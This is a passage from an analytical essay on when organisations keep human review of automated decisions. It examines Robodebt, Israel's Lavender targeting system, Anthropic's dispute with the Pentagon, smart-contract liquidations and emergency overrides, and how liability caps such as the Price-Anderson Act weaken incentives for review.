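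Michigan's financial outcome was less lopsided than Australia's. Its $20 million settlement was less than a third of the $66 million by which the penalty fund grew in that first year. The comparison is rough because the state also returned money to people it had cleared, and part of the growth presumably came from penalties for genuine fraud. Still, nothing suggests that MiDAS cost Michigan anything like what Robodebt cost Australia.

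Both cases are limited tests of the stakes argument, which is mainly about firms. An unemployed person can't take their claim to a competing welfare agency. Narayanan and Kapoor look to regulation where markets fall short, but here the government that would have regulated these systems was also running them.

### What a refund can't restore

Individually, these decisions look reversible, because a government can repay a wrongly collected debt with interest. It might reasonably have treated the caseworker's cases as low-stakes.

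The Royal Commission found at least three deaths by suicide that appeared to result from the debt notices, and the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind", The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* reported. Two of the dead were young men whose mothers gave evidence. Other people lived for years under suspicion of fraud, with debts they didn't owe, and the commission described lasting effects on their health and finances. Compensation paid in 2022 or 2026 doesn't undo a missed rent payment in 2017. In the first settlement, 54% of recipients got less than A$300 and a quarter got less than A$50, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. About 125,000 registered claimants will share the second, SBS reported, or roughly A$3,800 each on average.

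The harm from an error therefore depended on who received the letter, and a few recipients were in far more danger than one would expect from the sum. An official on the telephone might have noticed their distress, but the software had only an annual income and a fortnightly report, so it could not identify them.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. On automated decisions, it asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework, a clear route of appeal, published rules that outside experts could examine, and a body to monitor and audit such systems. It also recommended more face-to-face help for vulnerable people and more social workers. None of the recommendations would require an official to examine an automated debt before the letter goes out.

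## Military target lists: approval under time pressure

Robodebt's designers removed the caseworker, but armies that use software to find targets say that a person still approves every strike. Much of the public evidence about how that approval works comes from Israel's war in Gaza, which began after Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023. Israeli intelligence officers have told reporters that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing that could kill a whole family. The Israeli military disputes their account.

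### What the officers described

*‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation by +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They described Lavender, a program that scores almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program learns the characteristics of known militants and looks for them in the rest of the population. Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a potential target. At its peak, the sources said, Lavender marked about 37,000 people, most of them supposedly junior fighters.

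About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found that Lavender was correct for about 90% of them. According to the sources, the army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. One senior officer, identified as B., said he spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. Another program alerted officers when a marked man came home, and the air force then bombed the house, usually at night.

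If this account is right, the approval was nominal, like the Cigna doctors' signatures. The check could hardly have caught the most common mistake B. described, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

A 10% error rate across 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. If the sample contained 300 names, the true rate could plausibly have been from 7% to 14%, which would mean about 2,600 to 5,100 people. But the sample could only measure errors at the cut-off score in use at the time. B. said that on days when targets ran short, officers lowered the cut-off, and Lavender began to pick out police and civil defence workers. The error rate was probably higher on those days, when commanders were also pressing hardest for names.

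### The military's denial and the other evidence

In a statement to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed targets. IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

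The Guardian's report on Lavender adds little independent support because, as Fortune (2024) noted, +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper. A later New York Times investigation is more useful. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) draws on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Three officers said that some units treated a listing in Lavender as enough to confirm a militant, while officers in other units insisted on hearing the person talk about his role in Hamas. The military replied that superiors would have overruled anyone who relied on Lavender alone. Sixteen soldiers and officials described Lavender as one of the databases holding suspects' phone numbers and addresses, which partly fits the IDF's description.

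Sources in the Washington Post's investigation, which the NZ Herald republished, confirmed the scoring. Two people said the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to support a Lavender prediction and cut the requirement to one when the war began. A soldier said poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. The IDF told the Post that its tools had made a human-led process more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

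Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a February 2023 talk in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described a machine-learning tool for "finding new terrorists". The organisation believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The talk is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial that it tries to predict who is a terrorist. However, Human Rights Watch could not establish when or where the military used its tools, or how much other intelligence it used with them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that outsiders can't fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

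The evidence that a scoring tool exists is strong, and several separate accounts indicate that some units barely checked its output. Whether this was general policy remains in dispute, and nobody has shown how many people died because of it. The +972 sources also differ on timing. One said the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only a week or two, but others said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war.

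### How many minutes each target could get

The average time available to review each target is the reviewers' total hours divided by the number of targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said that analysts used to produce about 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and that an AI system called the Gospel, which mostly identifies buildings, produced 100 a day. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December, or about 360 a day excluding the week-long truce.

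According to the Post, about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock, and vetting a target took between three minutes and five hours. If 100 of them each spent eight hours a day on vetting, that would total 800 hours a day.

| Targets a day | Average time for each | Share that could get a five-hour check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 hours | all |
| 160 | 5 hours | all |
| 360 | about 2 hours 15 minutes | 44% |
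| 2,640 (37,000 names in two weeks) | 18 minutes | 6% |

If a rule requires checks that take five hours and commanders want 360 targets a day, the staff can follow the rule for fewer than half of them. Unless the army adds reviewers or accepts fewer targets, the checks have to get shorter despite the rule, so a commander who sets the quota also determines how thoroughly staff review each target. Five officers told the Times that many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day. B. recalled superiors shouting, "Bring us more targets."

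Even so, a shortage of staff doesn't explain a 20-second check. If only ten officers had vetted all 37,000 names in two weeks, they would have had nearly two minutes for each. At 50 names a day, B.'s checks would have taken him about 17 minutes. Officers also had to locate people and plan strikes, so they couldn't have spent the whole day on review, but they could probably have spent more than 17 minutes.

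Another +972 source gave a different reason. He thought verifying a senior commander was worth an officer's time, but for a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it". On this account, the army rationed review by the target's military value. The harm from a mistake doesn't depend on that value, since a wrongly identified man and his family die whether or not the army thought he was important.

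Checks also go out of date. Kingsley describes a strike in November 2023 meant to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad. Officers had last checked his location seven hours earlier. He survived because he had left, but the strike killed two women.

### Who paid for mistakes, and who paid for delay

Delay, as in missile defence, is a much larger obstacle to human review than reviewers' wages. If a five-hour check costs $300, the machine errs 10% of the time and the reviewer catches 80% of its errors, the wages are justified once an error does more than $3,750 of harm. But careful checking might also let one suspect in five escape. At the same error and catch rates, review would then be worthwhile, even ignoring wages, only if a mistaken strike counts for at least 2.5 times as much as a missed militant.

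The army's own rules suggest how it weighed missing a fighter against killing civilians. Kingsley reported that on 7 October it authorised mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. The +972 sources had put the limit for a junior militant at 15 or 20. By accepting 20 civilian deaths to kill one fighter, the army treated missing him as at least that serious. A mistaken strike that killed the wrong man and 15 relatives would count as 16 deaths, far short of the 50 needed to justify the check.

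This depends heavily on how many suspects would have escaped. If one in 20 would have, a mistaken strike would need to count for only 12.5 deaths to make the check worthwhile, which it does even by the army's weights. A Patriot crew has only minutes to stop a missile, but a man who sleeps at home tonight may well be there tomorrow. The deadline for most of these strikes came from the pace of the campaign.

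Israeli commanders believed that delay would endanger Israelis. A senior officer told the Times that the leadership changed the rules because it thought Israel faced an existential threat and feared an invasion by Hamas's allies. The harm from a wrong name fell on families in Gaza, not on the side approving the strikes. The army also had little idea how great that harm was, since 11 officers said it rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a later joint investigation, compared Israeli intelligence's count of dead militants with the total death toll. The 83% figure covers every cause of death, not just AI-assisted strikes, and would be lower if the database missed some militants.

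The army was more careful when it bore the consequences itself. Three +972 sources said that it used unguided bombs on junior suspects to save expensive precision bombs, and one said that it stopped bombing them mainly to conserve munitions. From November 2023, amid an international outcry, it also halved the number of civilians that officers could endanger when attacking low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat. This suggests that outside pressure can make decision-makers bear some of the consequences of the harm they do to others, although the shortage of bombs also encouraged restraint.

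More careful identity checks would not have prevented most of the permitted harm. Suppose the army strikes ten marked men, one of them marked by mistake, and each strike kills 15 bystanders, for a total of 151 civilian deaths. A perfect reviewer would remove the wrong name and prevent 16 of those deaths. The other 135 would still occur because people set a limit that allowed 15 bystander deaths per strike.

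B. defended Lavender by saying he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. A grieving or vengeful reviewer may approve almost anything, but nobody seems to have measured whether such reviewers did worse than Lavender. Concern about their judgement could also justify using reviewers further from the fighting.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

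The United States uses AI in military operations, though public accounts include little detail about how closely anyone checks the results. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report that the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's Claude in March 2026 to support its bombing campaign in Iran. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that American forces also used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Neither account shows that Claude chose targets or that anyone acted on its output without review.

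By then Anthropic and the Pentagon were in open conflict over the terms of a $200 million contract. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on using Claude for surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons, which it argued AI models are not reliable enough to control safely. The Pentagon held that a private company should not be able to constrain military action. On 3 March, after Anthropic refused to drop the bans, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used two laws to formally exclude the company as a supply-chain risk.

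Courts have split on the two resulting lawsuits. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found the designation under one law "illegal and baseless", according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals judges didn't dispute Lin's view that the first law requires a bad motive, but held that the second doesn't. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and on 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing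 Bid* (2026).

The appeals court accepted as reasonable the Pentagon's fear that lives could be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, but neither court had to decide whether autonomous weapons are safe. The Pentagon's fear is another form of the argument against delay, in which hesitation endangers one's own forces.

Anthropic's refusal is some evidence for the stakes argument, because the company gave up military business, and by its own estimate risked billions of dollars, to keep people in control of lethal decisions when no law required it to. But the customer could respond by removing Claude from its systems, so one supplier's caution protects human review only if its competitors are equally cautious. A ban on autonomous weapons, as the Pentagon defines them, also wouldn't cover the practice the Israeli officers described, because an officer who approves a name in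 20 seconds has still intervened.

### What the military exclusion concedes

Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay, so Lavender can't refute their argument, but the exclusion narrows what anyone can infer from it. Killing the wrong family is about as serious and irreversible as a mistake can be. If the officers' accounts are right, analysts still spent less than two minutes on review, so high stakes alone are not enough to protect it. The natural check that Narayanan and Kapoor describe also needs someone who notices the errors and penalises the organisation for them, as customers, courts and regulators sometimes do with a company. Civilians in an enemy's territory have little means of doing either.

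Those conditions can fail in peacetime too. The patients whose insurers refused their claims and the Australians who received false debts also bore most of the harm from mistakes that others had decided not to look for. The distinction between military and commercial AI is less clear than it was in April 2025, because a commercial company sold the Pentagon the same family of models that it sells to software developers.

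## Smart contracts and automatic liquidation: transfers nobody reviews

Israeli commanders could at least say that a person had approved each strike. Developers of financial services on public blockchains often deliberately leave out human review, even though completed payments normally can't be reversed. This saves wages and time, but many users also fear a reviewer more than they fear an error, because someone who can stop a mistaken payment can also stop a legitimate one or take the money.

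### Money held by a program

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many independent computers keep in identical copies. Users propose transactions, and the computers check them against shared rules and add the valid ones in batches called blocks. To spend money, a holder signs with a private key, a secret number that works like a password nobody can reset. The network checks the signature but not the reason for the payment, so a thief who has the key can spend as freely as the owner. No bank can reverse a transfer. Undoing one would require most of the people who run the computers to agree to change the record, which they won't do for an ordinary mistake.

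Ethereum, a blockchain that started in 2015, stores programs called smart contracts, which can hold money and pay it out automatically. Anyone can send a contract a request, and if the request satisfies the code, the payment normally takes effect within a minute. Supporters call this principle "code is law". A contract follows its code even when a faulty rule sends money to the wrong person, and nobody can correct the code unless its developers included a way to change it.

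### A loan that liquidates itself

In a lending contract, some users deposit money in a shared pool and others borrow from it. Borrowers are usually anonymous, so lenders can't check their income or sue them. Each borrower therefore deposits collateral worth more than the loan, and the contract keeps a health figure:

health = (value of collateral × limit) / debt.

Suppose a borrower deposits $15,000 of ether, Ethereum's currency, owes $10,000, and faces a limit of 80%. The health figure is 15,000 × 0.8 / 10,000, or 1.2. If the price of ether falls by 20%, the collateral is worth $12,000 and the figure drops to 0.96. Once the figure is below 1, anyone may repay part of the debt and take collateral at a discount, which is called liquidation. If a liquidator repays $5,000 and receives $5,250 of ether, the borrower has $6,750 of collateral left against a $5,000 debt, and the figure recovers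 to 1.08. The liquidator earns the $250 difference as a reward for acting quickly.

| Fall in the price of ether | Value of collateral | Health figure | Position of the lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15,000 | 1.2 | Safe |
| 16.7% | $12,500 | 1.0 | Safe, and liquidation is about to become possible |
| 20% | $12,000 | 0.96 | Safe if someone liquidates soon |
| 30% | $10,500 | 0.84 | The collateral only just covers the debt and the liquidator's 5% |
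| 40% | $9,000 | 0.72 | At least $1,000 is missing |

Liquidators have to act while the collateral falls from $12,500 to $10,500, a further drop of 16%. That may take weeks in a calm market and minutes in a crash, so a person who examined each loan would often be too late, as with missile defence. But the limit is a design choice. If it were 50%, liquidation could begin when the collateral was worth twice the debt, and the price would have to fall by another 47.5% before lenders were at risk. Borrowers would need much more collateral, but a person would usually have time to review the loan.

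A contract also can't look up the price of ether. It relies on an oracle, a service that writes market prices onto the blockchain, and a wrong price can cause a sound loan to be liquidated. In March 2026 Aave, the largest lending system of this kind, valued one token about 2.85% too low, which set off about $26 million of liquidations (Miller, 2026, *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations*). An error of that size pushes the health figure of a loan backed by the token below 1 if it was under about 1.03, and many borrowers stay that close to the limit to increase their returns.

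### The DAO

The DAO, launched in April 2016, was an investment fund run by a smart contract. More than 18,000 people put in about 11.5 million ether and were to vote on how to invest it. An investor who disagreed could withdraw, but the contract sent the money before it reduced the investor's balance. In June an attacker used a program that requested another withdrawal each time a payment arrived, before the contract had reduced the balance. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million.

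The contract's rules locked the withdrawn ether for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue. In July most of them adopted a software change that moved the ether to a new contract, from which investors could reclaim it. A minority thought this betrayed the principle that nobody can alter the record, and they kept running the original version, which survives as Ethereum Classic.

Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, cite the episode as evidence that immutability depends on governance when the stakes are high. Immutability also depends on how much a reversal would disrupt other users. The stolen ether had stayed put, so reversing the theft affected almost nobody else. When hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, Ethereum's users did not reverse the theft, although it was some 30 times larger in dollars.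 The thieves had quickly moved the money through many addresses, and rewinding the record would have cancelled many unrelated payments.

### Collateral sold for nothing

MakerDAO, another Ethereum lending system, lets borrowers lock up ether in a "vault" and receive Dai, a token designed to stay worth one dollar. Holders of its MKR token vote on its rules. In 2020 it auctioned the collateral of failing vaults to bidders called keepers, who mostly used automated programs. The proceeds were meant to cover the debt and a penalty, with the rest going to the vault's owner.

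On 12 March 2020, ether fell by more than 30% as markets panicked about the coronavirus, according to The Defiant's *Ether Plunge Tests DeFi Giant While Ripple Effects Have Just Begun* (2020). So many people sent transactions that the fee for getting one processed soared. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* explains that its price feeds worked, but their updates were delayed like everyone else's transactions. According to Consensys, the late prices gave some owners time to rescue their vaults, while others were liquidated as soon as the update arrived. Many keepers couldn't get their bids through, so those who paid high fees won ether with bids of zero.

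Cryptonewz (2020) cites research by a group called Whiterabbit that found 1,462 of 3,994 liquidations (36.6%) gave away the collateral for free, worth $8.325 million in total. The owners lost less than that because they kept the Dai they had borrowed. If the auctions had worked, the owners might have received up to $2.5 million more, according to The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020). Much of the rest should have repaid their loans. Because it didn't, Maker was left about $6 million of Dai short.

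A human auctioneer would surely have withdrawn a lot whose only bid was zero. A minimum price written into the contract would also have stopped the sale, without a reviewer, so the accident is as much evidence of careless design as of missing human review. It also shows how a calculation about speed can go wrong, because the network that made fast liquidation possible was slowest when everyone needed it.

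### The liquidations of October 2025

On 10 October 2025, a surprise US announcement of tariffs on Chinese imports set off a far larger wave of liquidations. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) puts the total at over $19 billion in 24 hours. That figure is the size of the positions, not the money their owners lost. For example, a trader who puts up $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position loses about $1,000 when a 10% price fall wipes out the position.

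Most of this happened on futures exchanges, where traders make leveraged bets on prices, rather than in lending contracts like Aave's. On a centralised exchange such as Binance, a company holds the customers' money and runs the liquidation software. It can stop the software or compensate a customer, so the company decides whether a liquidation is final. Outsiders can also see less of what happened. Binance no longer publishes data on individual liquidations, so *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) had to infer the course of the day from indirect measures.

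If a losing trader's deposit doesn't cover the loss, the exchange normally pays the winner from an insurance fund. That night the liquidations used up insurance funds, and several exchanges turned to auto-deleveraging, which closes winning positions by force (*Autodeleveraging*, 2025). On Hyperliquid, an exchange that runs on its own blockchain, software closed positions worth $2.047 billion in about five minutes, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026). Some traders hold a winning position only to balance a losing one elsewhere, so a forced closure could leave them exposed in a falling market.

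*Autodeleveraging* found that the value of open positions afterwards stayed nearly 50% lower on Hyperliquid but recovered to its earlier level on Binance. If customers reliably punished exchanges for harsh liquidations, open positions would probably have stayed lower on both, although traders may have had other reasons to leave Hyperliquid.

### Real loans on unbacked collateral

In April 2026 a lending system lost money even though its own code had no fault. KelpDAO, a small crypto project, issues rsETH, a token that represents ether earning interest. Its bridge, which moves the token between blockchains, should have released rsETH on Ethereum only after destroying the same amount on another blockchain. A single automated verifier checked each message, and on 18 April it accepted a forged one, so the bridge released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, to an attacker.

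According to Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)*, the attacker used 89,567 rsETH tokens as collateral on Aave and borrowed ether worth about $193 million. The contracts and price feeds worked as designed but had no rule about where collateral came from. A loan officer might have asked why unknown customers wanted to borrow so much against tokens they had just received.

Depositors feared that their money was gone and rushed to withdraw it, which emptied the ether pools. The empty pools also weakened liquidation, because a liquidator who seized ether could get only a claim on the pool. Aave estimated that it would have $123.7 million of unrecoverable debt if Kelp spread the loss over every rsETH holder, or $230.1 million if the loss fell only on holders outside Ethereum's main network.

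People intervened at several points. Kelp froze the attacker's receiving address in time to block the release of another 40,000 rsETH, worth nearly $100 million. Nine people hold Aave's emergency keys, and any five of them can act together. The keyholders froze rsETH lending 77 minutes after the theft, according to Galaxy, but the attacker already had the ether by then.

Three days after the theft, the Security Council of Arbitrum, a separate blockchain that relies on Ethereum for security, went much further and moved 30,766 ether, about $70 million, to an address the attacker didn't control. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council briefly changed a core contract so that it could send a transaction as if it were the attacker, then restored the contract. Nine of the 12 members backed the action, ForkLog reported, after what one of them called "countless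 hours" of debate. Most users who replied to the notice approved, but several pointed out that the council had shown it could move anyone's money and had published no criteria for doing so.

### What an emergency switch is worth

Arbitrum's council holds one of many emergency powers that developers have added since 2016. Some contracts have a pause button, which a few keyholders or an elected council can press. Some also delay changes to their own code, often by several days, so that users who object can withdraw first. This is like the cloud provider's 48-hour delay on deletions, except that it protects users from the people who control the contract. Emergency powers usually bypass the delay, because a thief would use the time too.

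Elem and Talmon compiled 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and judged that emergency powers could have applied to 601 of them. People used such powers in 130 cases. In 52 cases with verified details, small groups of keyholders typically took about 30 minutes to act, councils took 60 to 90 minutes, and token-holder votes took days or weeks. Their model adds up the harm done before anyone responds, the disruption from the response, and the ongoing burden of giving someone the power, which users bear even if nobody uses it.

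Suppose, to see how the fear of a reviewer affects the calculation, that a contract holds $200 million and has a 5% chance each year of an attack that drains $1 million a minute.

| Who can stop the contract | Response time | Loss in an attack | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | $200 million | $10 million |
| A vote of token holders | 3 days | $200 million | $10 million |
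| A council | 75 minutes | $75 million | $3.75 million |
| A few keyholders | 30 minutes | $30 million | $1.5 million |

The keyholders save users $8.5 million a year on average. If they could also steal everything, a chance of theft above 4.25% a year would outweigh that saving. Users who think the chance is higher are right to refuse a switch, however large the sum at stake. The simple review threshold omits this reason to avoid oversight because it accounts for a reviewer's cost and carelessness but not for the risk of theft.

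In the example, the switch could still save some funds, but some attacks take everything in a single transaction. Elem and Talmon put the success rate for containing losses at 38% for keyholders and 54% for councils, though only nine cases involved councils. Votes had the highest rate, at 88%, but there were only five, and most were attempts to recover money after the theft.

A closer comparison comes from Balancer, an exchange built from smart contracts. Its developers let people pause each trading pool only for a fixed period, after which nobody could interfere. When an attacker exploited a flaw in November 2025, that period had ended for the older pools, and they lost money. The team paused newer pools and contained the loss. Differences between the versions may also have affected the outcome.

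Nobody forced developers to bring people back in this way, which supports one part of the stakes argument, that large losses make organisations want human control. But these people watch for trouble and act after the first wrong payment instead of reviewing transfers. Their role is much closer to the monitoring and fail-safes that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer.

### Tokens that somebody can freeze

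Whether anyone can recover a stolen token depends on who issued it. Tether and Circle issue stablecoins, tokens that each company promises to redeem for a dollar, and their contracts let them block any address. On 29 October 2026 hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest theft of cryptocurrency on record. They got in through an engineer's computer and used an internal AI tool to take over two other engineers' wallets, according to The National's *Binance receives Abu Dhabi court order to 'freeze' assets after $6.3bn heist* (2026). The theft did not result from a contract failure.

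White's *Binance hacked for around as much as $5.5 billion, some frozen* reports that Tether froze at least $1.567 billion of the $1.768 billion stolen in its token, and Circle froze about $800 million of $823 million. Bitcoin and ether generally can't be frozen this way. A month earlier, thieves had taken $388 million from another exchange, Bitget, mostly in ether and XRP, and issuers froze about $318,000, according to The Block's *Binance*. Issuers thus froze around 90% or more of the stolen stablecoins, but under 0.1% of the Bitget haul. The frozen tokens remain recoverable because their issuers kept the power to block them.

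The power to freeze funds worries people who wanted money that nobody controls. Elem and Talmon list Tether's freeze in January 2026 of $182 million linked to Venezuela's state oil company, and another issuer's blocking of $107 million held by the investor Justin Sun. They also cite a scan of 166 blockchains that found 16 with active functions for freezing funds and 19 more that could add them with small changes.

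Once somebody can move the money, outsiders can also demand it. Arbitrum's token holders voted 90.96% in favor of giving the recovered ether to the victims of the Kelp theft, but The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reported that a court order obtained by people with older judgments against North Korea was blocking the transfer. The Defiant later reported that the court had allowed the ether to move to Aave's company while the claims continued. Courts in Abu Dhabi and the United States are handling the tokens stolen from Binance, and VOA's *Abu Dhabi court gives US orders priority* reports that about $825 million falls under both proceedings.

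### Who had agreed to the losses

People who use smart contracts have given more consent than a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi, because they chose the system and could in principle read its code. The DAO's investors accepted terms under which the code overrode any description of it, so the attacker could argue that the withdrawals were within the rules. Most of Ethereum's users rejected that argument, presumably because investors had agreed to be bound only by what they thought the code did.

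Maker's borrowers had accepted that the system would sell their collateral if its price fell, but they had hardly agreed to let it give the collateral away. They also had little say over the rules. Some asked why MKR holders had cut the minimum bidding time from three days to ten minutes, Cryptonewz reported. In September 2020 Maker declined to compensate the borrowers. MKR holders had the power to correct the error, but they had a financial reason not to, because they would have had to pay the compensation.

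After the Kelp theft, users who earned interest for insuring Aave were first in line to cover its loss. In Aave's *rsETH incident* (2026), a forum discussion, one of them objected that the documentation had cited only $400 of losses on $9.5 billion of loans in a single month, and that nobody had priced in a $196 million theft elsewhere. Depositors were next in line, The Defiant reported. Allied projects and individuals eventually restored the backing of rsETH, committing about $240 million within a week, according to Bloomberg's *DeFi Rescue Hurts Anti-Wall Street Pitch After $10 Billion Run*.

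The rescue spared users who had done nothing wrong, but it also protected traders who had borrowed repeatedly against the same token to increase their returns. A risk manager at a rival lender told Bloomberg that they might take bigger risks if they expected others to pay. Aave still suffered. Protos' *Aave TVL still down 43% since KelpDAO hack* reported that deposits had not recovered four months later. Part of that fall may reflect lower token prices, but Aave has a strong incentive to be more careful about what it accepts as collateral, and people can still review that decision before any automatic loan depends on it.

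## Nuclear power and AI liability: when the law caps the cost of an error

After the Kelp theft, other projects volunteered to cover a loss that would otherwise have fallen on Aave's users. In the American nuclear industry, sharing losses is compulsory. A federal law makes the owner of every large reactor contribute after a serious accident at any one of them, and limits how much they have to pay in total. That limit matters because high stakes discourage an organisation from removing review only if it bears the loss when something goes wrong.

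### The share of the loss that counts

Let *s* be the share of an error's cost that falls on the firm. The firm saves money by paying for review only if

*c* < *s* × *e* × *d* × *L*,

so its review threshold is *c* / (*s* × *e* × *d*). With a $10 review, a 1% error rate and a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, the threshold was $1,250. It rises to $12,500 for a firm that pays a tenth of the loss, and to $125,000 for one that pays a hundredth.

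A cap has a more drastic effect than a fixed share. If the firm never pays more than some amount *K*, it pays *K* for every error that does more than *K* in damage. Review then saves the firm money only if *K* is above the original threshold. In the example, a firm with a cap of $1,000 would expect a review to save it at most $8, so it would never spend $10 on one, however much damage the error could do.

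Suppose an automated system could cause a $100 billion disaster, and keeping human reviewers lowers the chance of this by 0.1 percentage points a year. The reviewers cost $20 million a year. On average they prevent $100 million of damage a year, so society is $80 million a year better off. But a firm worth $1 billion can lose at most $1 billion, so the reviewers save it only $1 million a year.

| What the firm stands to lose | Yearly value of review to the firm | Result of paying $20 million for review |
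|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 million | $19 million worse off |
| $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million worse off |
| $20 billion | $20 million | Breaks even |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $80 million better off |

The smallest firm in the table could estimate every probability correctly and still dismiss its reviewers. Its incentive to be careful stops growing once the damage reaches $1 billion, whereas under the stakes argument care would keep increasing with the damage.

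### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if it can't pay what a court orders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) modelled how this affects behaviour before an accident. An injurer chooses a level of care, *x*, and more care lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*). The best level for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*, the cost of care plus the expected loss, where *L* is the loss if an accident happens. An injurer whose assets are smaller than *L* can lose only those assets, so each extra precaution saves it less and it takes less care. If its assets are small enough, it takes no care at all.

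In Shavell's simplest example, someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm treats the potential loss as only $30,000. He also describes an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may skimp on safety, and it may build a plant it would not have built if it had to pay for all the damage.

Whether review is worth its cost to a firm depends partly on the legal standard. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes, so review only makes a payment less likely. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took proper care pays nothing. Suppose the yearly chance of the $100 billion disaster is 0.3% without reviewers and 0.2% with them. Under strict liability, review is worth its cost only to a firm with at least $20 billion to lose. Under a negligence rule, if courts treat review as proper care, it removes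 the firm's whole expected liability, and the threshold falls to about $6.7 billion. A firm worth $1 billion would still do without review.

Compulsory insurance is an obvious remedy, since few such firms would buy full cover voluntarily. For the person with $30,000, for example, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses they would never have borne themselves. If the firm in the example had to insure the full $100 billion at a fair price, it would pay $200 million a year with reviewers and $300 million without, so it would choose to spend $20 million to keep them.

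This works only if the insurer can tell whether the reviewers are doing their job. If it can't, the premium is the same either way and the firm saves $20 million by dismissing them. Shavell notes that insurers can check the installation of a safety device fairly easily but may not know how well a utility trains its operators. An insurer could likewise count the reviewers without learning whether they examine anything, so it might pay for nominal sign-off.

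A premium of $200 million a year would also put many firms worth $1 billion out of business. That is the right outcome if the activity isn't worth its risks. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can also shut out firms that have few assets but ought to be allowed to operate. The earlier paper considers other remedies, including making parent companies liable for their subsidiaries, criminal penalties and direct safety regulation. Regulators can require the missing precaution only if they know what it is, and regulation doesn't make the firm pay for the harm that still occurs.

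### What Price-Anderson does

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because it accepted that private companies wouldn't build reactors if an accident could expose them to unlimited claims. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) calls the liability limits crucial to establishing the industry, which still considers them necessary for building more reactors. In 2024 Congress extended the government's power to cover new reactors through 2065.

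The law now provides two layers of compensation for the public. Each plant site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, and a court can add a 5% surcharge. With 95 reactors in the pool, the two layers total about $16.3 billion. Beyond that the industry owes nothing, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay more and how to fund it. Owners pay their shares in instalments of no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so victims of a severe accident could wait more than six years for the full amount.

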